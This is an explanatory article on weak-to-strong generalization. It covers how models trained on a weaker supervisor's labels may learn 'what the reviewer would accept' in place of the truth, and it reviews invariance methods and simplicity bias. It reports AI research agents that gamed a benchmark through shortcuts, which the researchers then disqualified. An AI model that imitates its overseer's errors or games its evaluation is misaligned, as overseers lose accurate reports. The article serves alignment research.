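# Can invariance principles make weak supervision elicit the intended concept instead of a salient proxy?

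## Why can the same labels teach two different concepts?

In supervised learning, a training algorithm adjusts a model until its outputs match the labels that a person or another program has attached to the inputs. In weak supervision, the supervisor (the person or model that produces the labels) is less capable than the model being trained, so some of the labels are wrong.

AI developers care about weak supervision because they want to use models for work that people cannot fully check. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code, where no human reviewer could reliably tell whether the code is safe to run. They hope that earlier training on text and code has already given a large model internal representations of many properties a trainer might care about, so that the reviewer's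 imperfect labels only have to pick out the right one. When that works, the strong model becomes more accurate than its supervisor, which is called weak-to-strong generalization. When it fails, the model learns to predict what the supervisor would say, including the supervisor's errors, which is called supervisor imitation.

The two outcomes can produce identical scores on the same data, and most of the difficulty of the subject starts there.

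### A reviewer and a hundred answers

Suppose a reviewer marks answers to factual questions right or wrong, and developers train a strong model on those marks. They plan to use the model on questions the reviewer has never seen, and they want it to report whether an answer is true. Truth is the intended concept, meaning the property the developers want the model to report or act on. But the marks also fit another property, which is whether this reviewer would accept the answer. That property is a proxy, meaning it agrees with the training labels often enough for a model to learn it instead of the intended concept.

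Take a hundred answers, with invented numbers:

| Kind of answer | How many | Is it true? | Would the reviewer accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and convincing | 50 | yes | yes |
| False and plainly wrong | 40 | no | no |
| False but convincing | 7 | no | yes |
| True but unconvincing | 3 | yes | no |

The two concepts agree on 90 of these answers, so a model that has learned truth and a model that has learned acceptance both classify all 90 correctly. Both would also score 100% on 90,000 more answers of the same two kinds. The models differ only on the ten disputed answers, and someone has to know the truth about those answers to tell which model has learned it. The model that learned truth gets all ten right when scored against the truth and none when scored against the reviewer's marks, and the reverse holds for the other model.

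Some evidence supports giving the reviewer more false acceptances (seven) than false rejections (three). *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) counts the errors of language models that judged other models' answers. In 14 of 20 settings, at least 70% of the errors came from accepting wrong answers, though one pairing of weaker models split its errors about evenly.

Training on a grader's verdicts is easy to set up, but checking the result against the truth requires reference answers. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) trains two open language models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, on 750 short factual questions. A model earns one point when a grader accepts its answer, nothing when the grader rejects it, and half a point for "I don't know". The experimenters then test the models on about 750 new questions and use reference answers to recompute the same reward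 with the truth in place of the grader's verdict. Even with reference answers, they needed a second check by a stronger model, which human annotators agreed with on 93% of items. The same test would not work for a million lines of code, which have no reference answers.

### Cows on grass, camels on sand

Image classification has a similar ambiguity. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) imagine a collection of photographs in which most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts. A neural network trained on the collection fails on easy photographs of cows on a sandy beach, because it reached a low training error with the simple rule that green landscapes mean cows and beige landscapes mean camels. The colour of the ground is a spurious feature, which is an input feature whose relation to the label changes from one source of data to another.

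That story is a thought experiment. The cow on the beach goes back to *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which printed a commercial image tagger's output for three photographs. The tagger labelled a cow in a pasture "cow" with 99% confidence. For a cow by the sea, its top five labels included "water", "beach" and "seashore", but not "cow".

Three photographs are weak evidence, but the same researchers also tested a network on pictures from wildlife cameras at 20 fixed spots in the American Southwest. They trained it on pictures from ten of the spots. It misclassified 19.06% of pictures taken at those spots on other days and 41.04% of pictures from nine new spots, although the overall mix of species was similar. Cropping each picture to the animal cut these error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%. The error rate at the new spots was still more than twice as high,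 so the wider scenery is probably not the whole explanation.

Each camera spot in that study is an environment, meaning a source or condition of data collection with its own distribution of inputs and labels. The difference between the training spots and the new ones is a distribution shift, which is any difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is later used on.

Ordinary training does little to discourage a rule like "green means cow". Its technical name is empirical risk minimization (ERM), and it looks for the model parameters $\theta$ with the lowest average error on the pooled training data:

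$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ its label, and $\ell$ the penalty for a mismatch between the model's output and the label. Every example has equal weight, so if 95% of the cows stand on grass, a rule that fails only on the other 5% adds little to the total penalty. Researchers therefore often report worst-group accuracy along with average accuracy. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst, often the one where the proxy predicts the wrong label.

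Average accuracy can be much higher than worst-group accuracy. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) turned the cow example into a dataset by placing photographs of birds on new backgrounds, with most waterbirds on water and most landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A network trained with ERM reached 97.3% average accuracy on new images and 60.0% on the worst group. In a second dataset, where the task was to tell blond from dark hair and blond men were rare, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%.

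The same network was 100% accurate in every group of the bird images it trained on, so it had fitted all 56 exceptions without learning a rule that worked reliably on new birds. Lopez-Paz (2026) hypothesizes in *Against All Likelihood* that networks quickly learn a simple pattern that covers the majority of examples and merely memorize the minority that contradicts it, which would explain this result.

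### Which concept do the labels favour?

The bird photographs had correct labels, but the reviewer's marks may be less helpful, depending on which of the hundred answers are in the training set and who marks the ten disputed ones.

| Training set | Labels that "it is true" fits | Labels that "the reviewer would accept it" fits |
|---|---|---|
| The 90 undisputed answers | 90 of 90 | 90 of 90 |
| All 100, with an expert's correct marks | 100 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
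| All 100, with the reviewer's own marks | 90 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

If both concepts give the same answer on every training example, the labels contain no information about which one to prefer. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) study how to get a model to report facts that its own predictions already depend on. Their example is a model that answers questions about security-camera footage. One possible model reports what happened in the room, while another, which they call the human simulator, reports what a person would conclude from the video. If the human labels contain no mistakes, both have the same training loss. In Lopez-Paz's arithmetic example, a network that adds three-digit binary numbers perfectly may have memorized a table of sums without learning to carry, and nobody would find out until it was tested on a four-digit number.

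Something other than the labels must then determine which concept the model learns. One candidate is salience, meaning how readily a model's existing representations make a concept available to training. The colour of a landscape is easier to read off an image than the shape of an animal. It is harder to tell which of two concepts is more salient to a language model, and studies measure salience in different ways. One measure that Burns and colleagues use is the accuracy of a linear classifier fitted to the model's frozen internal activations. They also warn that future models will probably have salient representations of human behaviour. "What a person would say" could then be at least as easy to learn as "what is true".

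If an expert marks the disputed answers correctly, the proxy makes ten visible errors in the training data. The trainer can then look for examples that contradict the proxy, give them more weight, or collect more of them. The bird photographs are an example of this case, because their labels name the bird whatever the background. As the 60% figure shows, the examples that contradict the proxy may still be too few, or too easy to memorize, to change what the network does on new images.

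With the reviewer's own marks as labels, the advantage reverses. Predicting truth now gives ten training errors and predicting acceptance gives none, so an algorithm that minimizes training error selects acceptance, the wrong concept. Christiano and colleagues point out that any mistake by the human labeller favours the human simulator, which copies the mistake. Burns and colleagues expect that with unlimited data, plain training on a weak supervisor's labels would end in perfect imitation of the supervisor. Real training runs stop well short of that limit, so they could turn out better.

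This reversal is specific to weak supervision. A person labeling photographs writes "cow" whether the cow is on grass or on sand. Cows and grass appear together because of where the photographers happened to go, so there are exceptions, and the labels are still correct in those cases. The link between the reviewer's acceptance and the reviewer's mark has no exceptions, because acceptance produced the mark, so adding more answers marked by the same reviewer will never supply a counterexample.

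Weak supervisors make systematic errors that a model can learn. For example, a reviewer might regularly accept confident answers with impressive citations. Burns and colleagues describe the errors in their weak labels as dependent on the example, and much harder to address than uniform noise. Random errors would be a milder problem because no concept predicts them, and they tend to cancel out over a large dataset.

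When the supervisor is itself a model, an ordinary spurious feature can cause label errors of this kind. A weak model trained on very few images of cows on sand may label such cows "camel", and the strong model then trains on those labels as if they were correct. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, therefore treat weak labels as a different source of bias from the usual one. They trace this bias to both the supervisor's training data and the unlabelled data it then labels.

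A trainer cannot, in general, detect this problem just by comparing the outputs of several supervisors. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) proves this with a small construction. Each input has three coordinates, $u$, $z$ and $v$, each independently $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. One supervisor outputs $2u+z+v$ and another outputs $-2u+z-v$. The student, the model trained on their outputs, can represent only combinations of $u$ and $z$, so it learns $2u+z$ from the first supervisor.

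Suppose the truth is $\frac{1}{2}u+v$ in one possible world and $-(\frac{1}{2}u+v)$ in another, and that neither supervisor behaves differently in the two worlds. The student's mean squared error is 4.25 in one world, which is worse than its supervisor's 3.25, and 8.25 in the other, which is better than its supervisor's 11.25. The trainer cannot tell which world it is in from any amount of unlabelled data, so any rule for guessing whether the student has improved on its supervisor must be wrong at least half the time in at least one of the worlds.

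The proof applies only when the student cannot fully represent the truth (here, it cannot represent the $v$ part). It also assumes that the trainer has no anchors, which are examples with known true labels. The result need not hold for a trainer who has some, but anchors are scarce in weak supervision.

### The hope behind invariance

The hope is that an accidental link between a feature and the label will change when data are collected under different circumstances, while the link between the intended concept and the label stays the same. A trainer who keeps the data from each set of circumstances separate could then favour the stable link without knowing in advance which feature is spurious.

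Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of two sets of photographs from different countries. In one, 80% of the cows stand in green pastures, and in the other 90% do. Pooling and shuffling the pictures, as is common practice, hides this difference and makes green a good clue to cows. Keeping the sets separate reveals that the strength of the clue varies, while cows look the same in both. An invariance objective trains a model to favour features whose relation to the label is the same in every training environment. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed, is one such objective. According to *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), IRM requires the spurious correlations to vary across the training environments and the relevant relationship to stay the same.

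Lopez-Paz, who co-invented IRM, has since come to hope that invariance can identify truth in general, not just cows in pictures. If one enormous source repeats that the capital of France is Berlin and every other source contradicts it, a sensible reader dismisses the claim, however often it appears. He concedes that the evidence for IRM over ordinary training was limited. Another difficulty, which the cow pictures don't have, is that a trainer can collect answers on many topics and from many places, but if the same reviewer marks them all, the reviewer's habits appear in every environment.

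That leaves two questions. Can anyone predict which concept a model will learn from a given set of weak labels, before it is tested on answers where the concepts differ? And can a trainer change which concept it learns, through the training objective or the choice of data, without the correct labels whose absence caused the problem?

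## What do strong models learn from weaker supervisors?

Researchers can test which concept a model learns from weak labels by creating such labels for questions with known answers, then scoring the trained model against those answers. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI did this in December 2023. Nobody could run the experiment with human supervisors and models far more capable than humans, so they used small language models in place of the humans and large ones in place of the future models. Much of the later research on weak-to-strong generalization copies this design or offers explanations for its results.

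### How the experiment works

The team splits a correctly labeled dataset for one task in half. They finetune a small pretrained model on the first half, meaning they continue its training on those examples. This small model is the supervisor, and its predictions on the second half are the weak labels. They then finetune a large pretrained model, the student, on the weak labels. For comparison, they finetune another copy of the large model on correct labels. That copy's accuracy is the ceiling, an estimate of how well the large model can do the task when its labels contain no errors.

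All the models share GPT-4's general design and pretraining data, and the largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. The team used three kinds of task:

- **Language datasets.** They converted 22 public datasets, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, into yes-or-no questions on which guessing scores 50%.
- **Chess puzzles.** The model has to give the best move in a position. Supervisor and student each trained on 50,000 puzzles.
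- **Reward modelling.** The model predicts which of two chatbot replies a human rater preferred. Companies use such predictors to train assistants, and the data here came from ChatGPT's own training.

In reward modelling, even the "correct" labels are human opinions, so the task tests whether a student can recover the raters' preferences from a small model's guesses about them, not whether the raters were right.

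To compare results across tasks, the team reports the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student accuracy} - \text{supervisor accuracy}}{\text{ceiling accuracy} - \text{supervisor accuracy}}$$

A student that imitates its supervisor perfectly has a PGR of 0, and one that does as well as it would have with correct labels has a PGR of 1, or 100%.

A side experiment on images gives convenient numbers. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, labelled photographs with 56.6% accuracy. The students were simple classifiers on top of DINO, a family of networks that had learned from images without any labels. With a large DINO network, the student reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct ones, so its PGR was

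$$\frac{64.2-56.6}{74.9-56.6} = \frac{7.6}{18.3} \approx 41.5\%.$$

With a smaller DINO network, the two accuracies were 60.7% and 63.7%, which gives a PGR of 57.8%. The less accurate student has the higher PGR because the gap it had to recover was smaller.

### How much of the gap did students recover?

With plain finetuning on weak labels, students outperformed their supervisors in almost every pairing, but by very different amounts:

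| Task | PGR with plain finetuning | As the student gets larger |
|---|---|---|
| Language datasets (median) | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | PGR rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 40% when the two models are close in size | PGR falls |
| Reward modelling | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% | Little improvement |

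Reward modelling is the task closest to how companies train assistants, so the poor result there is the most worrying of the three. The team concluded that ordinary training on human feedback will probably scale poorly to models more capable than people.

Beating the supervisor is also a fairly weak test. Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, argue that a student should count as a success only if it also beats the same strong model without weak training. They criticize Burns and colleagues for leaving out that comparison. The criticism is fair for the main results, although an appendix includes the comparison for chess. There, some students with very weak supervisors played better than those supervisors but worse than the same model without finetuning.

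In bootstrapping, a small model supervises a slightly larger one, which then supervises a still larger one, and so on. This improved PGR on chess, where small increases in model size worked better than large ones. It made little difference on the language datasets and none on reward modelling.

### Letting the student disagree

Burns and colleagues wanted the student to learn what the supervisor was aiming at without copying its mistakes. Their most successful method on the language datasets adds a second term to the training objective, the auxiliary confidence loss:

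$$L(f) = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), \hat f_t(x)\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the student's probability that the answer is "yes", and $f_w(x)$ is the supervisor's. CE is cross-entropy, a standard penalty for the mismatch between a predicted probability and a target. The new term, $\hat f_t(x)$, is the student's own prediction rounded to 1 if it exceeds a threshold $t$ and to 0 otherwise. The team sets $t$ so that half of each batch rounds to 1, because half the correct answers are "yes". The weight $\alpha$ rises from 0 over the first fifth of training to a maximum of 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest.

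The formula trains the student on a blend of the supervisor's label and the student's own. If the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and the student leans towards "no", the student's own label is 0. The target is 0.9 at the start of training, but once $\alpha$ reaches 0.75 it is $0.25 \times 0.9 + 0.75 \times 0 = 0.225$, which pushes the student towards "no". In effect, the student first learns the task from the supervisor and then relies increasingly on its own predictions.

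For the weakest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%. The student agreed with the supervisor less often, mainly because it copied fewer mistakes. In a few cases it matched the truth more closely than it matched the labels it had trained on.

The second term, though, strengthens whatever rule the student's predictions already follow after brief training, whether or not that rule is correct. On these datasets, that rule was usually closer to the truth than the supervisor was. If the student had begun by predicting what a reviewer would accept, the term would have made it more confident in those predictions.

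The gain also depends on the student being much more capable than the supervisor. Burns and colleagues found that the confidence loss did slightly worse than plain finetuning for smaller students. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports a similar result for text classification, with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model supervising an 8-billion-parameter one. On data like the training data, plain finetuning had a PGR of 31% and the confidence loss 17%. On data from a different distribution, the PGRs were 11% and 0.5%. These percentages are less precise than they look because, on the first kind of data, the ceiling was only 1.6 points above the supervisor, so a PGR of 31% means a gain of half a percentage point of accuracy.

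### Do students copy their supervisors' errors?

PGR alone does not show whether a student's remaining errors are its own or copied from its supervisor. Burns and colleagues looked for copying in several ways.

When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy against the truth often rose early in training, then fell well before the end of the first epoch (one full pass through the data). Ordinary overfitting comes from seeing the same examples repeatedly. These students had not yet seen any example twice, so they must have been learning a general pattern in the supervisor's errors.

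Stopping training at the best moment would have raised PGR on the language datasets by about 15 percentage points compared with training to the end, and by about 10 compared with stopping when agreement with held-out weak labels was highest. On reward modelling, it would have raised PGR by about 5 points. But finding the best moment requires correct labels, so the team calls this "cheating" and uses it only as a diagnostic.

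They also measured how often student and supervisor gave the same answer. With plain finetuning, this agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so the students were copying some of its errors. Larger students copied fewer errors, which surprised the team because larger models have more capacity to fit any set of labels. They suggest that the errors of smaller pretrained models may be hard for larger ones to fit, at least with limited data.

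This is encouraging only if human mistakes are equally hard to fit, and an appendix gives reasons to doubt that they are. In one experiment, the team built a supervisor whose errors a student could reproduce exactly. Both were linear classifiers on a language model's internal representation of science questions, but the supervisor could use only some of the coordinates, while the student could use all of them. The student ended up hardly better than its supervisor. When the team instead trained the student on correct labels with some flipped at random, at the same overall error rate, it became much more accurate than its labels.

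The most informative version combined random and systematic errors. The student was trained on labels from a supervisor that used 300 coordinates, with random flips added. Its accuracy recovered to roughly what the supervisor's had been before the flips, and no further, because training averaged out the random errors but kept the systematic ones.

They then flipped labels in the language datasets according to various rules, matching a real weak model's error rate each time. Some sets of labels were wrong on the longest questions, some on the shortest, and some on the questions where the strong model was most confidently right. PGR varied widely across these sets. Students learned the "wrong on long questions" pattern much faster than they learned the mistakes of a real weak model.

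In the most extreme test, the team wrote the supervisor's verdict into every question by adding either "I think this is correct" or "I think this is incorrect", along with "What do you think?" Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence loss, it fell from around 0.8 to 0.046, with large variation between tasks. The student had the same knowledge of the subject and the same labels as before. The main change was that it could more easily tell what the supervisor's opinion was, and this was enough to make it learn the proxy.

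This is a worst case, because a real reviewer's verdict is not printed in the question. But human opinions may well be salient to future models, whereas nobody had trained the GPT-4 models to predict a much smaller model's errors. Burns and colleagues therefore warn that their main results may understate how much future models will imitate their supervisors.

### How salient was the intended concept?

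If a strong model learns a proxy when the proxy is easy to read, it should learn the intended concept when that concept is even easier to read. Burns and colleagues tested this idea with several measures of salience.

In one test, models were prompted with questions from seven of the language datasets, with either no worked examples or five correctly answered ones. Most models did poorly, but five examples were enough for the largest to compete with full finetuning on many tasks. The intended concept was therefore easy to elicit from the strongest students without any weak supervision.

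This may be partly an artifact of the choice of tasks. The pretraining data probably contained similar science questions, along with people's answers to them. A future model might work out things that no human has written down, and such knowledge could be harder to elicit. The image experiment partly eases this concern, since DINO was trained without classification labels and its students still recovered about half the gap.

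The team also tried to increase salience directly. Before finetuning students on reward modelling, they trained them to predict the text of the conversations and replies, without using the raters' preferences. This generative finetuning raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. Combined with "cheating" early stopping, it brought PGR to about 30–40%. Some of the replies came from people or stronger models, so the students may have learned something about what a good reply looks like.

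Another measure was the linear classifier on frozen activations, known as a linear probe. Average accuracies on a subset of the language datasets were:

| Procedure | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fit a probe to the original model, using correct labels | 72% |
| Finetune the model on weak labels, then fit a probe using correct labels | 78% |
| Finetune the model on correct labels | 82% |

Finetuning on a set with some incorrect labels closed 60% of the gap between the probe and full finetuning. It made the correct answers easier to read from the activations.

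This does not mean that the model had adopted the intended concept. After weak finetuning, its own answers were noticeably less accurate than the probe's 78%, so the model represented more of the truth than its answers reflected. The probe found that information using correct labels, which a trainer with only weak supervision does not have. The experiment also did not measure how easily a probe could recover the supervisor's verdict after finetuning. The verdict matches the truth on most examples, so finetuning could have made both more salient, and the verdict more so.

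Burns and colleagues suggest first finetuning on weak labels to make the concept more linearly represented, then using a simpler method to pick it out. The second step still needs a way to distinguish the truth from the supervisor's verdict, which probes that use no labels are meant to provide.

*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures salience over the course of pretraining, using hundreds of saved checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo, two families of open language models. Students from early checkpoints failed to beat their supervisors, and later ones succeeded after a fairly sharp transition. Success correlated with how far the model represented high-level concepts as linear directions in its activations. Many other abilities improve during pretraining too, so the correlation does not prove that linearity is the cause.

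Their mathematical model suggests why a good starting point might matter. It treats the student as a direction $w$ and the intended concept as another direction $v_*$. Near $v_*$, the gradient of the loss on weak labels satisfies

$$\langle \nabla L_{\text{weak}}(w),\, w - v_* \rangle \;\ge\; \mu \lVert w - v_* \rVert^2 - \phi \lVert w - v_* \rVert.$$

The left side measures how strongly training pulls the student towards the truth. The constant $\mu$ describes how steep the loss is, and $\phi$ bounds how far the supervisor's bias can distort the gradient. The right side is positive whenever the distance to the truth exceeds $\phi/\mu$. A student that starts in the right region therefore improves until it is about that close, and then the supervisor's bias can prevent further improvement. A student that starts from a random direction makes no progress in this model, even with correct labels.

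### Why can a student beat its supervisor?

Several theories explain how a student could avoid errors it is trained to copy. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), most assume that the student has more capacity than the supervisor, is regularized differently, or stops training early. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes an earlier framework in which students improve because they cannot fit the supervisor's mistakes.

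*Accuracy Is Not Value* makes that last idea exact for a simple linear student. Let $f$ be the truth and $e$ the supervisor's error. Let $P$ pick out the part of a function that the student can represent, and $Q$ the part that it cannot. The student's mean squared error is then

$$\lVert Qf \rVert^2 + \lVert Pe \rVert^2.$$

The student misses any part of the truth that it cannot represent, and it also learns the supervisor's errors when it is able to represent them. In one example, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in each of two situations, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other. This matches the appendix experiments of Burns and colleagues, in which students learned very different things from equally accurate labels. These results are not reassuring about stronger models, which can represent more kinds of error.

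Classification has a similar limit. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, write $d$ for the average difference between two models' predicted probabilities, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. With $F^*$ for the truth, $F_w$ for the supervisor and $F_{sw}$ for the student, they prove that

$$d(F^*, F_{sw}) \;\ge\; d(F^*, F_w) - C\sqrt{d(F_w, F_{sw})}$$

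for some constant $C$. The student can improve on the supervisor only as far as it disagrees with the supervisor, and disagreement is exactly what training on weak labels minimizes. A matching upper bound has a plus sign in place of the minus, so disagreement can make the student worse just as easily.

A similar result holds for calibration. When a well-calibrated model is 70% confident, it is right 70% of the time. If $d(F_w, F_{sw})$ is 0.01, for example, the student's calibration error must be within 0.2 of the supervisor's, on a scale from 0 to 2. A student that closely imitates an overconfident supervisor will therefore be badly calibrated too.

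These results concern the size of the error, while Somerstep and colleagues focus on which concept the student picks up. They treat a pretrained model as a mixture of concepts, such as personas, each with its own way of answering. The supervisor's labels come from the right concept but execute it badly. In their main example, a small model answers questions in the style of a pirate and gets facts wrong. When asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, it names John Wayne instead of Paul Newman.

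Plain finetuning teaches the strong model both the supervisor's style and its mistakes. In their model, keeping the strong model closer to its original behaviour doesn't solve the problem, because it replaces the supervisor's bias with the original model's. They propose refinement, in which the trainer shows the strong model several weakly labelled examples in a prompt, has it write new answers to the training questions, and finetunes it on those answers. They prove that, under their assumptions, the chance of inferring the wrong concept shrinks exponentially with the number of examples.

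In one test, GPT-4o-mini learned from Llama-2-7B, and GPT-4o graded the answers from 1 to 10 on content and style. Refinement scored 7.33 for content and 7.99 for style, while bootstrapping scored 3.79 and 8.42. A rough substitute for the confidence loss scored 7.92 and 2.38, so it preserved the facts but lost most of the pirate style.

The proof assumes that the supervisor's labels are uncorrelated with every concept except the intended one. This is reasonable for pirates, since a strong model is unlikely to already have a concept of "a pirate who makes this small model's factual errors". It fails for the reviewer's marks on the hundred answers if the model has a concept of what reviewers accept. That concept fits the marks better than truth does, so a model that infers the best-fitting concept from examples will infer that one.

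Refinement has limits even without a competing concept of that kind. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) uses a more general version of the same framework. Because the strong model does not know how the weak labels are biased, it can misjudge which concepts they indicate, and some error remains however much data the trainer collects. The paper constructs a procedure that does converge on the truth, but describes it as idealized and notes that it may not be practical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

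Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explain in more detail how training could bring out a concept that the student already half knows. In their model, the true reward is a sum of parts, one for each task, and each part depends on a single direction in the input space. Pretraining has only narrowed the direction for a task down to an $s$-dimensional subspace. They prove that training on the weak model's outputs can then find the direction with about $s^{3/2}$ examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, and that this number does not grow with the full dimension of the input. The student also keeps what it knows about other tasks if enough of its neurons are devoted to them.

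They contrast this with standard finetuning, which can make the student forget tasks whose directions resemble the new task's. But their standard finetuning draws its inputs from the whole space, while the weak-to-strong version draws nearly all of them from the relevant subspace, so the advantage may come more from the inputs than from the weak labels. Their theorem also assumes that every neuron of the weak model already points almost exactly in the right direction. It therefore explains how a student can sharpen a concept its supervisor has mostly learned, but doesn't cover a supervisor that has learned a different concept.

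### Results with newer models

Experiments on newer models confirm that plain weak supervision recovers only part of the performance gap. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat to supervise Qwen3-4B-Base on chat preferences and on checking mathematics and code. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on chat preferences, and their best PGR was 0.23.

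They then gave the problem to nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the same study, the agents reached a PGR of 0.97 after 800 combined hours, at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. Their second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on coding, where the strong model's predictions without training, which the method relied on, were much less accurate.

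One of the agents' methods estimates how likely the supervisor is to be wrong on each example, based on signals such as the supervisor's confidence and whether the strong model agrees with it. Where the supervisor seems unreliable, the method uses the strong model's own prediction instead. It reached a PGR of 0.78 on chat preferences. When the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, accuracy rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They attribute this to how they measured the strong model's own preferences, which gave too weak a signal to correct the labels. Like the confidence loss, the method works only if the intended concept is already accessible.

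*Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) instead uses reinforcement learning, with successive versions of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model teaching an 8-billion-parameter one. The students reached high scores on four mathematics benchmarks much sooner than students trained with the comparison methods. Because differences in response length may have affected the results on instruction-tuned models, the paper repeats the test on base models, where the effect is smaller.

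A larger qualification to the 0.97 is that the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the PGR each time, so correct labels guided the search even though the agents never received them directly. A trainer with only weak labels could not have searched this way. Some agents also found shortcuts. On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, and stopped using the supervisor. Others grouped coding solutions by the model that had written them, because some models were right more often. The researchers disqualified these entries, but their tests on harder, out-of-distribution questions had not exposed the shortcuts, because methods that relied on such patterns did well there too.

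## Does a preference for simple rules predict which concept is learned?

When several concepts fit the same labels, a trained network tends to use a rule that is quick to learn or short to describe. Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias. It suggests that a model trained with weak supervision will learn whichever concept is simplest for it among those that fit the labels well enough. This prediction is useful only if "simple" and "well enough" have definite meanings and can be measured before training.

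### Networks that ignored all but the simplest feature

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets in which several features predict the label perfectly but require rules of different complexity, measured by the number of straight pieces in the simplest boundary between the two classes. A "linear" coordinate has one class on the left and the other on the right, so the boundary needs only one piece. It needs four along a "five-slab" coordinate, where the classes alternate in five bands. One dataset has a single linear coordinate and 49 five-slab ones. An image version places a handwritten digit above a photograph, always pairing a zero with a car or a one with a truck.

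To find out which feature a trained network depends on, the team shuffled only one feature's values among the test examples, so that it no longer contained information about the label. If performance drops to chance, the network depended on that feature, and if the outputs stay the same, the network did not use the feature.

Shuffling the linear coordinate reduced the network's performance to chance. Shuffling all the five-slab coordinates together changed neither its performance nor its confidence, even with 249 complex features and only one simple one. On the images, four standard architectures relied on the digit and not the photograph, even though the photographs alone were enough for one of them to reach 95.4% accuracy.

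Networks relied on the simple feature even when it was less accurate. In another dataset, the best rule based on the simple coordinate was 95% accurate, while each seven-slab coordinate predicted every label. Networks trained on the seven-slab coordinates alone reached 100% accuracy. When the noisy simple coordinate was included, networks used only that coordinate and reached about 95%. A search over learning rates, batch sizes and other training settings did not change this.

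These datasets are artificial, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the same thing happens more widely. Their measure of complexity also doesn't apply to language, because nobody knows how to count the straight pieces in a concept like "this answer is true".

### Measuring simplicity in bits

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use a measure that applies to any concept. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the same $N$ inputs, and the sender wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. The sender can first describe a rule $p$ for predicting labels, then send whatever extra information the receiver needs to correct its predictions. Ignoring a part that is the same for every rule, the expected cost is

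$$\text{cost}(p) = L(p) + N \cdot D(p).$$

$L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the rule. $D(p)$ is how many more bits per label the rule needs, on average, than a perfect predictor (formally, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true label probabilities and the rule's). The theory predicts that a network trained on $N$ examples will use the rule that needs the fewest bits in total.

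With few examples, the description dominates and a crude rule wins. With many, the excess bits add up until a more accurate rule pays for its longer description. The switch from rule 1 to a more complicated and more accurate rule 2 comes at

$$N = \frac{L(p_2) - L(p_1)}{D(p_1) - D(p_2)}.$$

Genuine randomness in the labels adds the same number of bits under every rule, so a reviewer's random errors don't favour any of them. But a rule that predicts the reviewer's systematic errors saves bits on each label those errors affect.

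The formula may also explain the results on Shah and colleagues' noisy dataset. In a tenth of the examples, the simple coordinate gives no clue to the label, so a network that relies on it needs about one extra bit for each of those labels, or 0.1 bits per label on average. Suppose the network needs 5,000 labels (an invented figure) to learn the complex feature, and uses up to one bit on each. It would then switch to the complex feature at about 50,000 labels, ten times as many as it needs to learn that feature on its own.

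Description length sounds hard to measure for a network with millions of parameters, but prequential coding gives an estimate. A network predicts each label after training on all the earlier ones, and the number of bits needed to encode that label is its loss $\ell_i$. Early losses are high because the network has not learned the rule yet. The description length is the total excess over the final network's loss:

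$$L(p) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left(\ell_i - \ell_{\text{final}}\right)$$

By this definition, a rule is simple if the network learns it from few examples. If the network uses one extra bit on each of its first 500 labels and none afterwards, the rule's complexity is about 500 bits. Retraining after every label would take too long, so the team retrained only at exponentially growing dataset sizes.

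### Digits, colours and watermarks

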